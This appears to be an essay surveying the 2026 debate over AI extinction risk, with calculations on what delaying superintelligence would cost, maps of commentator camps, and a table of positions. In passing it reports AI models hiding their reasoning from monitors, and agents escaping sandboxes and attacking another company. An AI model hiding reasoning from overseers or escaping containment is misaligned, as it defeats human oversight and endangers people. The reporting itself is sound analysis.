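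Plan C also needs a lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, estimates that Anthropic may have a lead of less than a month when it needs to use it. Even with the help of brilliant AI systems, a month of alignment research is far less than the years Alexander would like. The estimate also weakens his case because a company with a shorter lead gives up less by stopping now.

Decker agrees with Alexander, mainly because he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone in the next three years. Like Pinker, he thinks an AI would still depend on people to keep it running. He adds that new models need too much computing power to improve themselves overnight. He compares stopping now with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, which later looked silly. If he is right about the three years, careful companies should save their caution for later. But they would then have to recognise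 the last safe moment when it comes, which could be difficult. In November, insiders told Axios that some unreleased models had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them.

### What a year's delay would cost

Delay has a downside even if every rival agrees to it. About 170,000 people die every day, which is roughly 60 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's 8 billion people. If a well-behaved superintelligence would end all deaths, each year of waiting would mean 60 million deaths that it could have prevented. Extinction would kill all 8 billion, so a year's delay has to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive.

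This slightly overstates the cost. Someone who dies during the delay loses their chance of a long life only if the AI would have turned out well. For short delays, a better rule is

required cut = share of people who die in a year × (1 − extinction risk).

| Extinction risk without the delay | Cut needed, in percentage points | Share of the risk that the year must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (median superforecaster, 2022) | 0.75 | More than all of it |
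| 5% (median AI researcher) | 0.71 | 14% |
| 10% | 0.68 | 7% |
| 25% (within Alexander's range) | 0.56 | 2% |
| 95% | 0.04 | 0.04% |

On these assumptions, someone who agrees with the superforecasters should oppose any delay, because even perfect safety would not make up for a year of waiting. For Yudkowsky and Soares, delay does almost no harm, since the AI would have killed the same people anyway. A researcher with the typical 5% estimate should support a year's delay only if the extra work would remove at least a seventh of the danger. That seems possible in a young field with many obvious experiments left to do, but nobody has measured how much a year of work would help.

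The slow pace of medicine matters less than one might think. If superintelligence needed ten years of clinical trials to end death, a year's delay would still mean 60 million more deaths, only ten years later. How much AI could extend life matters much more. If it gave everyone 20 extra years instead of centuries, the 60 million people who died because of the delay would lose 1.2 billion years of life in total. Extinction would take about 60 years from each of 8 billion people, or 480 billion years in all, so the cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay falls to 0.25 percentage points.

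Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* did so much to spread the fear of AI, has now worked through such sums in detail. He objects to comparing AI with Russian roulette, because everyone alive is already dying. He compares it with a dangerous operation for a fatal heart condition. His simplest model sets 40 more years of life without superintelligence against about 1,400 with it, which is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the machine kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy whenever

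(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever *x* is below about 97%.

Few people would take that bet, which offers a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life and a 97% chance of dying today. Most of us value next year more than a year many centuries away. The model also compares launching now only with never launching. Bostrom's later models account for people's preference for years that come sooner, and for safety research that lowers the risk while we wait. In those models, the best delay is usually a few years at most, except where the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

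The speed of research affects how long we wait. In a hypothetical example, the risk starts at 20%, and we keep waiting as long as the next year's research would remove more risk than the rule requires.

| How fast research reduces the risk | Cut in the first year | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Halves it every year | 10 points | 4 years |
| Removes a tenth of it every year | 2 points | About 10 years |
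| Removes a fiftieth of it every year | 0.4 points | None |

Waiting soon becomes unnecessary if progress is very fast, and is pointless if progress is very slow. Bostrom finds the same pattern and suggests moving quickly to the brink of superintelligence, then pausing briefly before using it fully. This is close to Alexander's Plan C, although Alexander regards that plan as a last resort.

People with the same beliefs about AI could also disagree about when to launch it because they differ in age. A person who cared only about their own survival would want a year's delay if it cut the risk by more than their chance of dying that year. That chance is about 0.07% for a healthy 20-year-old and around 15% for a 90-year-old. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people should accept more.

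A long pause is much harder to justify by its benefit to people now alive. A twenty-year pause would mean about 1.2 billion deaths, or 15% of everyone. Someone who put the risk at 10% would lose by waiting that long even if the pause removed all of the risk. For someone who put it at 25%, the pause would have to cut the risk roughly in half to be worthwhile. A short pause might also become a long one by accident. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on massive investment, which would disappear during a pause and be very hard to restart. Grace replies to such fears that people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable.

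The calculation so far includes only people alive today. Suppose that 80 billion more people would live if humanity survived. Extinction would then mean the loss of 88 billion lives, and the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay would fall from 0.75 percentage points to 0.07. Most advocates of delay rely on an argument like this, often with far larger numbers.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, thinks the usual case for delay is mistaken because it depends on an unstated preference for the human species. He argues that an AI that killed everyone, unlike an asteroid, might go on to build a civilisation of its own. If its machines could be happy, an impartial utilitarian would have to count their happiness too, and human extinction would be terrible mainly for the people it killed. He adds that anyone who puts the risk below about 15% has good personal reasons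 to want AI sooner.

Barnett's critics answer that he has given no evidence that such a civilisation would be worth as much as ours. He replies that they have given no evidence that it would be worth less. We can include this uncertainty in the calculation.

| Value of an AI civilisation compared with a human one | Future lives lost to extinction | Cut needed for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 billion | 0.07 points |
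| Half | 40 billion | 0.13 points |
| Nine tenths | 8 billion | 0.38 points |
| Equal | None | 0.75 points |

The middle rows also apply to someone who sees a 50% or 90% chance that the machines' lives would be as valuable as ours and otherwise expects them to be worth nothing. Someone who is unsure, as Barnett recommends, is much closer to the advocates than to him. Barnett gets back to 0.75 points only if he is nearly certain that the machines' lives would be as good as ours.

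Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In a preface to the forum version, he says that other important factors would have to be considered before anyone could decide which timeline is best. Olle Häggström finds this too convenient. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that Bostrom should answer for what he chose to publish first, since politicians may read the paper as advice. He also thinks that most people care about more than the length of their own lives, and would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. That is a guess, but a poll could test it.

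Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom does not mention consent. A heart patient chooses the operation for himself, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would be operating on 8 billion people who had not agreed to it. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, but not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. Nobody has a way to ask them, and people would also die during a delay long enough to find one.

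## Where prominent commentators stand at the end of 2026

Since 2023, journalists, academics and bloggers have published at least half a dozen maps of the AI debate. Most show three camps, but the camps are rarely the same because each writer sorted people by a different question.

### Maps of the debate

The earliest attempts to sort commentators into camps followed the pause letter. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) described several competing groups within the technology industry alone. In June, Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized* (2023) extended beyond the industry and identified three extremes: people trying to ward off doomsday, Marc Andreessen, and Meredith Whittaker. Andreessen and Whittaker both connected bias in AI with earlier disputes over social media moderation, but drew opposite conclusions.

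In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders sorted people mainly by vocabulary. "Doomsayers" such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio talk about safety, "reformers" such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini talk about ethics, and "warriors" talk about terrorists and China. Schneier and Sanders largely agree with the reformers and call the doomsayers' priorities a misguided bet. Sam Altman had signed the extinction statement earlier that year, but they put him among the warriors because he wanted rules against criminals and terrorists that small competitors would struggle to afford. Yann LeCun, who fears neither extinction nor a Chinese victory, does not clearly fit any of the three groups.

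The LessWrong post *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* sorts people by what they fear most. Its "realists" fear powerful people who use AI, its "doomers" fear the end of the world, and its "boosters" fear missing the benefits. These categories predict alliances well. Doomers and boosters agree that AI will soon match people, while realists disagree. Doomers and realists agree that governments regulate AI too little, while boosters disagree. The categories also explain why LeCun and Melanie Mitchell were on the same side at the Munk Debate.

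Readers of the post soon found people who didn't fit its scheme. Bengio worries about both extinction and the concentration of power. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis were publicly afraid of AI and enthusiastic about building it. Robin Hanson thinks AI will matter enormously one day but not very soon. One reader suspected that many people share Hanson's view but that we seldom hear from them, because someone who thinks AI isn't a big deal has little reason to join an argument about it. The writer conceded that the scheme described positions better than people. It also puts some unlikely people together. The realists include both Gebru, who fears American technology companies, and the political writer Michael Lind, who fears China.

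*Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts people by how confident they are of disaster. "Doomers" such as Yudkowsky often put it above 95%, "worriers" range from below 0.1% to above 90%, and "dismissers" think the danger should play no part in policy. The range for worriers is too wide to be much use, because it covers people who want to stop AI research and people who want to push ahead with it. The post is more useful on dismissers, for whom it lists five possible reasons:

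- Dangerous AI is very far away.
- It will arrive slowly enough for society to adjust.
- Control will turn out to be easy.
- The proposed remedies are worse than the problem.
- It wouldn't be so bad if AI replaced us.

Somebody who gives the fourth reason may agree with the worriers about the danger and disagree only about what to do.

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), the newest academic classification, sorts people by the future they predict. Those who hold the dominance doctrine predict that whoever first builds superintelligence will use it to speed up their own AI research, extending their lead until they can easily disarm their rivals. Those who hold the extinction doctrine predict similarly fast progress but expect people to lose control of AI. Those who hold the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks while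 countries, companies and markets continue in recognisable form.

Two of the paper's four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence. The other two work at Conjecture, an AI company co-founded by Connor Leahy, whom *Three camps* names as a prominent doomer. Their outlook probably affected the map. Two of the doctrines assume that superintelligence is possible and may come soon, while the third covers nearly everybody else, from Andreessen to people who fear mass unemployment. Amadori and colleagues admit that this camp is the most mixed and that many experts hedge. They cite Amodei under all three doctrines, using his essays for dominance and replacement and his 10–25% estimate of catastrophe for extinction. The paper's main advantage over the earlier maps is that it takes the race between countries seriously. A government that believes in dominance might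 go to extreme lengths to stop a rival's AI programme, and a rival that believes in replacement would see this as unprovoked.

The table shows where four of the maps put five people. A dash means that the mapmaker did not place the person.

| | Schneier and Sanders | LessWrong post | *Three camps* | Amadori and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | – | Doomer | Doomer | Extinction |
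| Yoshua Bengio | Doomsayer | Doomer | Worrier | Extinction |
| Timnit Gebru | Reformer | Realist | – | – |
| Yann LeCun | – | Booster | Dismisser | Replacement |
| Sam Altman | Warrior | – | Worrier (a reader's suggestion) | Replacement |

The maps are fairly consistent about Yudkowsky, Gebru and LeCun, whose views have changed little in years. They differ most on Altman, who runs one of the most important AI companies.

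Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* groups people by their events, funders and online communities as well as their shared beliefs. The main tribes are AI safety, AI ethics, the technology investors close to the White House, and Trump's populist supporters. By this definition, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't count as a tribe, because nobody holds conferences or spends millions to promote the idea that AI is normal. The grouping is useful for seeing who has influence but little help in judging who is right. The six people pictured above McQue's NPR guide would also be hard to fit into any three camps.

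### Twenty-nine commentators

Asking about danger, research and slowing separately avoids much of this trouble. For each of 29 commentators, the table gives their answers and the date of the latest main statement behind them. "Danger" means a catastrophe caused by AI, unless the entry says otherwise. A dash marks an unclear position.

| Commentator | Date | Is the danger serious? | Is safety research worthwhile? | Should AI be slowed? |
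|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | 2026 | Yes | Yes, but too slow to succeed in time | Yes, by a global ban |
| Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | Nov 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | Oct 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, though he thinks it won't stop |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | Nov 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, before superintelligence |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | 2026 | Yes | Yes | Briefly, near the end |
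| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | Sept 2026 | Yes | Yes | – |
| Scott Alexander, blogger | Oct 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if rivals slow too |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, blogger | Nov 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | Nov 2026 | Expects superintelligence by 2030 | – | Would delay AI's work on new AI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Nov 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by law |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Nov 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, across the industry |
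| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Sept 2026 | Rejects Hinton's odds | – | Only products that makers can't control |
| Yann LeCun, computer scientist | Oct 2026 | No | As part of engineering | No |
| Steven Pinker, psychologist | Nov 2026 | Not of extinction | As part of engineering | Opposes a ban |
| Arvind Narayanan, computer scientist | 2025 | Not from superintelligence | Yes, to make society resilient | No |
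| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | 2023 | Yes, mainly from people's use of AI | – | Yes, signed the pause letter |
| Timnit Gebru, AI ethics researcher | 2023 | Present harms, not extinction | Wants transparency | Wants rules on what companies build |
| Robin Hanson, economist | 2023 | Not soon | – | – |
| Tyler Cowen, economist | Aug 2026 | Doubts it | Has funded some | No |
| Matthew Yglesias, columnist | 2026 | Takes it seriously | – | – |
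| Ezra Klein, columnist and podcaster | 2023 | Yes | – | Slow AI or adapt faster |
| Dave Karpf, media scholar | Sept 2026 | Not from superintelligence | Distrusts the field | Yes, by blocking data centres |
| Nicholas Decker, blogger | 2026 | Not within three years | – | No |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | 2023 | No | – | No |
| Donald Trump, president | Sept 2026 | No | – | No |
| David Sacks, White House adviser | 2025 | No | – | No |
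| Steve Bannon, broadcaster | 2025 | Yes | – | Yes, before superintelligence |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | 2025 | Yes | Wants official evaluation | – |
| Bernie Sanders, independent senator | 2025 | Yes, above all to jobs | – | Yes, by halting new data centres |

The entries from 2023 are the least reliable guide to current opinion, since a great deal has happened to AI since then.

Some entries also reduce a complicated view to a word or two. Hinton, for example, can look like a supporter or an opponent of slowing AI, depending on which of his statements one reads. In September he joined the calls to slow down, saying that the risk of losing control was significant but that experts were guessing at the odds, according to *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026). Three weeks later he told an interviewer that AI would not stop and that its benefits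 to science and medicine were too great to refuse. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he instead wanted companies to have to prove a model safe to an independent body before releasing it, as drug makers do, and said governments might have only a year or two to arrange this. Such a rule might not slow progress much if companies could train the next model while they waited for approval.

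Hinton also argued with Jensen Huang, whose company makes most of the chips that AI runs on. Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, reports that Huang said all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and called his estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction "not grounded on science". Hinton answered that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Huang has a point about the number, which Hinton more or less granted when he said that experts were guessing, but Hinton's argument doesn't need a precise number. A passenger who knew only that the chance of a crash was between 2% and 30% would also stay off the bus. The comparison fails in another way, because a passenger can wait for the next bus, while people disagree about whether a safer version of AI would come along if we didn't build this one.

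Constantin adds that on the day the *Guardian* published this reply, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in signing an open letter. The signatories want a global organisation to decide how securely developers must contain models that can hack, and to record escapes. In November, Bengio warned again that "we're racing towards huge dangers", words CBS News used as the headline of a profile.

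LeCun gave the opposite answer. He also called Amodei "deluded" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed leaky sandboxes for the summer's rogue agents (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). That explains how the agents got out, but not why they then attacked another company, which is what worries Hinton.

Christiano spoke alongside Hinton at the Hinton Lectures in November, where both men warned that time for safety work was running out, according to Shivaune Field (2026) in *‘Sock puppets’*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, and even odds of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. Christiano wants companies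 to pause work on better frontier algorithms until security and alignment catch up. His view carries some weight because he helped invent the training method behind chatbots and knows how these systems work, though that doesn't give him any special way of measuring the odds.

### Common and rare combinations

About a dozen of the 29 think the danger is serious and want some kind of slowdown. Eight doubt or reject the danger and oppose slowing. Most commentators therefore fall roughly into two camps, even though the two questions are logically separate. Researchers themselves are less clearly divided. In the survey that Field ran in Cambridge, many respondents agreed with statements from both sides.

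Ruth, who thinks the danger is serious but opposes a pause, holds the rarest combination of views. In 2023 the most powerful people in the industry held it, as the LessWrong readers pointed out, and the public found it baffling. Altman and Amodei have since endorsed limits. Bostrom now comes closest to Ruth, since he thinks AI could kill everyone but would delay it for a few years at most. Safety researchers who stay at AI companies may often agree with Ruth too, but they publish less commentary than Alexander does.

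Walter's combination is nearly as rare among prominent commentators. Karpf is the clearest example, because he thinks superintelligence is imaginary but would still fight the data centres. The combination is common among the voters who opposed data centres in November, few of whom gave extinction as their reason. Prominent commentators may therefore be a poor guide to why the public wants AI slowed down. Sanders is probably the closest to these voters of anyone in the table, since he talks mostly about jobs and wealth and in December 2025 called for a halt to new data centres.

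Hardly anybody says that safety research is worthless. LeCun and Pinker want control to be part of ordinary engineering, and Cowen has funded some safety research. But commentators mean different things by "safety". Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared "AI safety" to "election integrity", which everybody supports but defines differently. LeCun may mean a better sandbox, Gebru means disclosure of what data a company used, and Yudkowsky means a technique that nobody has yet invented. All three would welcome a government decision to double the safety budget, but they would disagree about who should receive the money.

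### Left and right

Prominent politicians' views of AI are surprisingly hard to predict from their party. Trump, Sacks, Bannon and Hawley are all on the American right, but they disagree about whether to restrain AI. Justen explains this as a contest within Trump's coalition between technology investors, who want to build quickly and keep regulators away, and populists, who distrust large technology companies and worry about jobs, children and religious values.

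The quarrel became public in July 2025, when Sacks and his allies tried to penalise states that regulated AI. Bannon, Hawley, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Rand Paul opposed them from the right, and Sanders and Elizabeth Warren from the left. The Senate rejected the measure 99 to 1. The investors tried again in November, and more than 290 state lawmakers signed letters opposing them. In December Trump bypassed Congress with an executive order that told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. Sacks stood beside him at the signing, and Bannon attacked the order as unenforceable.

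A senator could join a 99–1 vote to protect children from chatbots, to protect musicians from imitation, or to let states make their own laws, so the vote doesn't show that 99 senators fear superintelligence. The coalition can block a law that nearly all its members dislike, but it might split if it had to write one. Bannon signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, but nobody knows how many of its other members would vote for a ban.

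The goal of beating China doesn't separate the parties either, since everyone in Washington shares it. Safety advocates say regulation will help America win by building trust, while the investors say America will win if it leaves companies alone. Safety advocates also want to deny China advanced chips, while the investors want to sell chips widely so that the world depends on American technology. Justen suggests asking which policy a speaker is using China to promote.

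Voters divide by party on AI more than politicians do. In autumn polls, majorities in both parties said AI was moving too fast, but Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to want companies to slow down or stop. If more politicians follow their voters, the parties may move further apart.

### People who changed their minds

Dwarkesh Patel publicly changed his mind in November about how quickly AI will advance. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he explains why he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

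Some of his evidence comes from inside the companies. He cites METR's report on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's work. Over one summer, the OpenAI researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day to more than $7,000. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The spending figure is the weakest evidence of the three, because a researcher can run seven times as many agents without getting seven times as much done.

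AI's progress in mathematics influenced Patel most. In 2023 a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that AI proves things well but shows little sign of asking deep questions or opening new fields. Patel accepts this but argues that the weakness might matter far less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so they value new concepts more than a long list of solved problems. AI companies mostly want a method that makes training cheaper or models cleverer, and they don't much mind whether anyone understands why it works.

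Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which appeared in 2017. A friend of his who works on AI thinks somebody could have invented it two years earlier, since researchers already had its main ingredient. A machine that kept trying combinations of known ideas might have found it. That is plausible, but it is easier to see afterwards which ingredients belonged together. A new training recipe is also harder to test than a proof, which a computer can check with little computation. The recipe needs an expensive experiment, and it may work on a small model but fail on a large one. Patel's comparison is a good reason to expect faster AI research, but a weaker reason to accept his dates.

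Eleven days later, he answered his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). One reader, who used AI all day at work and wasn't seeing anything like what Patel described, asked whether he had a real job where he did the same. Patel replied that he had himself argued for a year and a half that models can't learn on the job as people do, and that this holds them back. He still thought it naive to expect GPT-6 to automate all office work. It is consistent to believe that AI will soon transform AI research and that it will fall short in other jobs, such as accounting, this year.

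Patel changed his mind about timing, which isn't one of the three questions in the table, but many of the reassuring answers depend on it. Andrew Ng had compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars because it seemed far off, and Decker would stop worrying for the next three years for much the same reason. If Patel is right, these arguments will soon stop applying.

Aaronson describes a slower change in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). Twenty years ago, he and his most sceptical colleagues would have said that AI could not take over the world without obvious warnings. They would have expected agents to break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, and then AI to solve Millennium Prize problems, before it was time to panic. He now thinks these signs have arrived, and he has no patience with people who respond by choosing new ones. This is a good challenge to anyone who once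 named such a sign. It has less force against Pinker or LeCun, who can say that hacking websites and solving maths problems show ability and carelessness but no drive to rule anybody. Their case would be stronger if they said what they would count as a warning.

Some earlier changes of position went further. In 1998 the young Yudkowsky declared that reaching the singularity as fast as possible was the "Interim Meaning of Life". He began to worry when he tried to design a friendly AI and never found a method that satisfied him. In 2010 he introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major funding, but Yudkowsky now wants a treaty to ban what they build. His co-author Nate Soares thinks time is running out, according to *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* from The Public's Radio. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy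 wrote a cutting critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. His foundation has since given more than $530 million to reduce risks from AI, and he joined Anthropic in January 2025.

Everyone in these examples came to take AI more seriously. The former believer whom David Deutsch's work persuaded went the other way, and there are probably more like him whom we never hear about, because someone who stops believing that AI will kill us all may simply take up another subject, while someone who starts believing it may write a book.

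Commentators can also move closer together without changing sides. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%, and Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. Both thought that even the lower figure called for a serious plan, and that America should stop antagonising China if it might need a treaty. They disagreed about how kindly future AI systems would treat us, and whether it means much that present ones are mostly pleasant. Their timelines also differ widely, with Kokotajlo expecting superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil giving 2040 as his median for full automation.

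### A warning from Beijing

The table covers only people in the American debate, though some of them live elsewhere. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theoretical journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance", which says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. The journal repeated the passage eleven days later in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026). According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post from November, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

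The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. The same paragraph describes forged recordings of politicians, AI attacks on water and electricity systems, and weapons that could escalate a conflict by mistake. The essay then discusses inequality, citing World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87% of large models and 91% of venture capital in AI. It also condemns "certain countries", plainly the United States and its allies, for export controls and exclusive clubs. Its first remedy is to use AI to govern AI, with faster work on trustworthy systems and on detecting risks.

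China's rulers have an interest in this argument, because a danger that no country can handle alone is a good reason for international institutions, and China has just founded one in Shanghai. But they could have made the case with deepfakes and cyberattacks, so their mention of human survival suggests that somebody senior takes that risk seriously or at least allows others to. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the dangers Anthropic's researchers described.

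China had dismissed Amodei's call to slow down as a Cold War tactic two months before the essay appeared. Its official position on the three questions is quite close to Ruth's. It considers the danger serious and the research worthwhile, but it won't accept a slowdown on America's terms. Trump also rejects the slowdown, though the two governments disagree about whether there is anything to fear.

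In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the British think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argued that governments should heed Anthropic's warning without letting it entrench American companies or intensify the rivalry with Beijing. Few Americans have reason to take this position, but people in a country without a leading AI company can more easily believe the warning while distrusting those who gave it.

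### Who gets heard

There is no list of everyone who comments on AI, so these 29 commentators can't be a random sample. They are in the table because they are well known or hold views that the others don't. If a dozen of them want AI slowed, we can't infer from that what share of informed people do.

A made-up example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that, out of 1,000 experts, 100 are very alarmed, 100 are very dismissive and 800 are unsure. Half of the experts at each extreme write for the public, but only one in 20 of the unsure do. The public then hears from 50 alarmed experts, 50 dismissive ones and 40 who are unsure. Unsure experts make up 80% of the profession but only 29% of the commentators, so the debate looks as if it is mainly between two equally large opposing groups.

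Journalists add a further filter when they choose whom to quote. In the best-known count, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen of the Reuters Institute analysed 760 British news articles about AI from 2018. A third of the sources were from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and nearly 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. The study shows that British coverage relied heavily on industry sources several years before ChatGPT, but it doesn't show who gets quoted in 2026, when many more academics and politicians talk about AI.

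Funders concerned about AI safety also support some of the coverage. Justen works at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which receives money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The CBS reporter who wrote about Bengio in November holds a Tarbell fellowship. Both disclosed the connection, unlike most of the influencers who were paid to praise the industry, and a funded reporter can still report accurately. But the funding may increase the number of articles about AI risk, so a rise in such articles is weak evidence that more experts have become worried.
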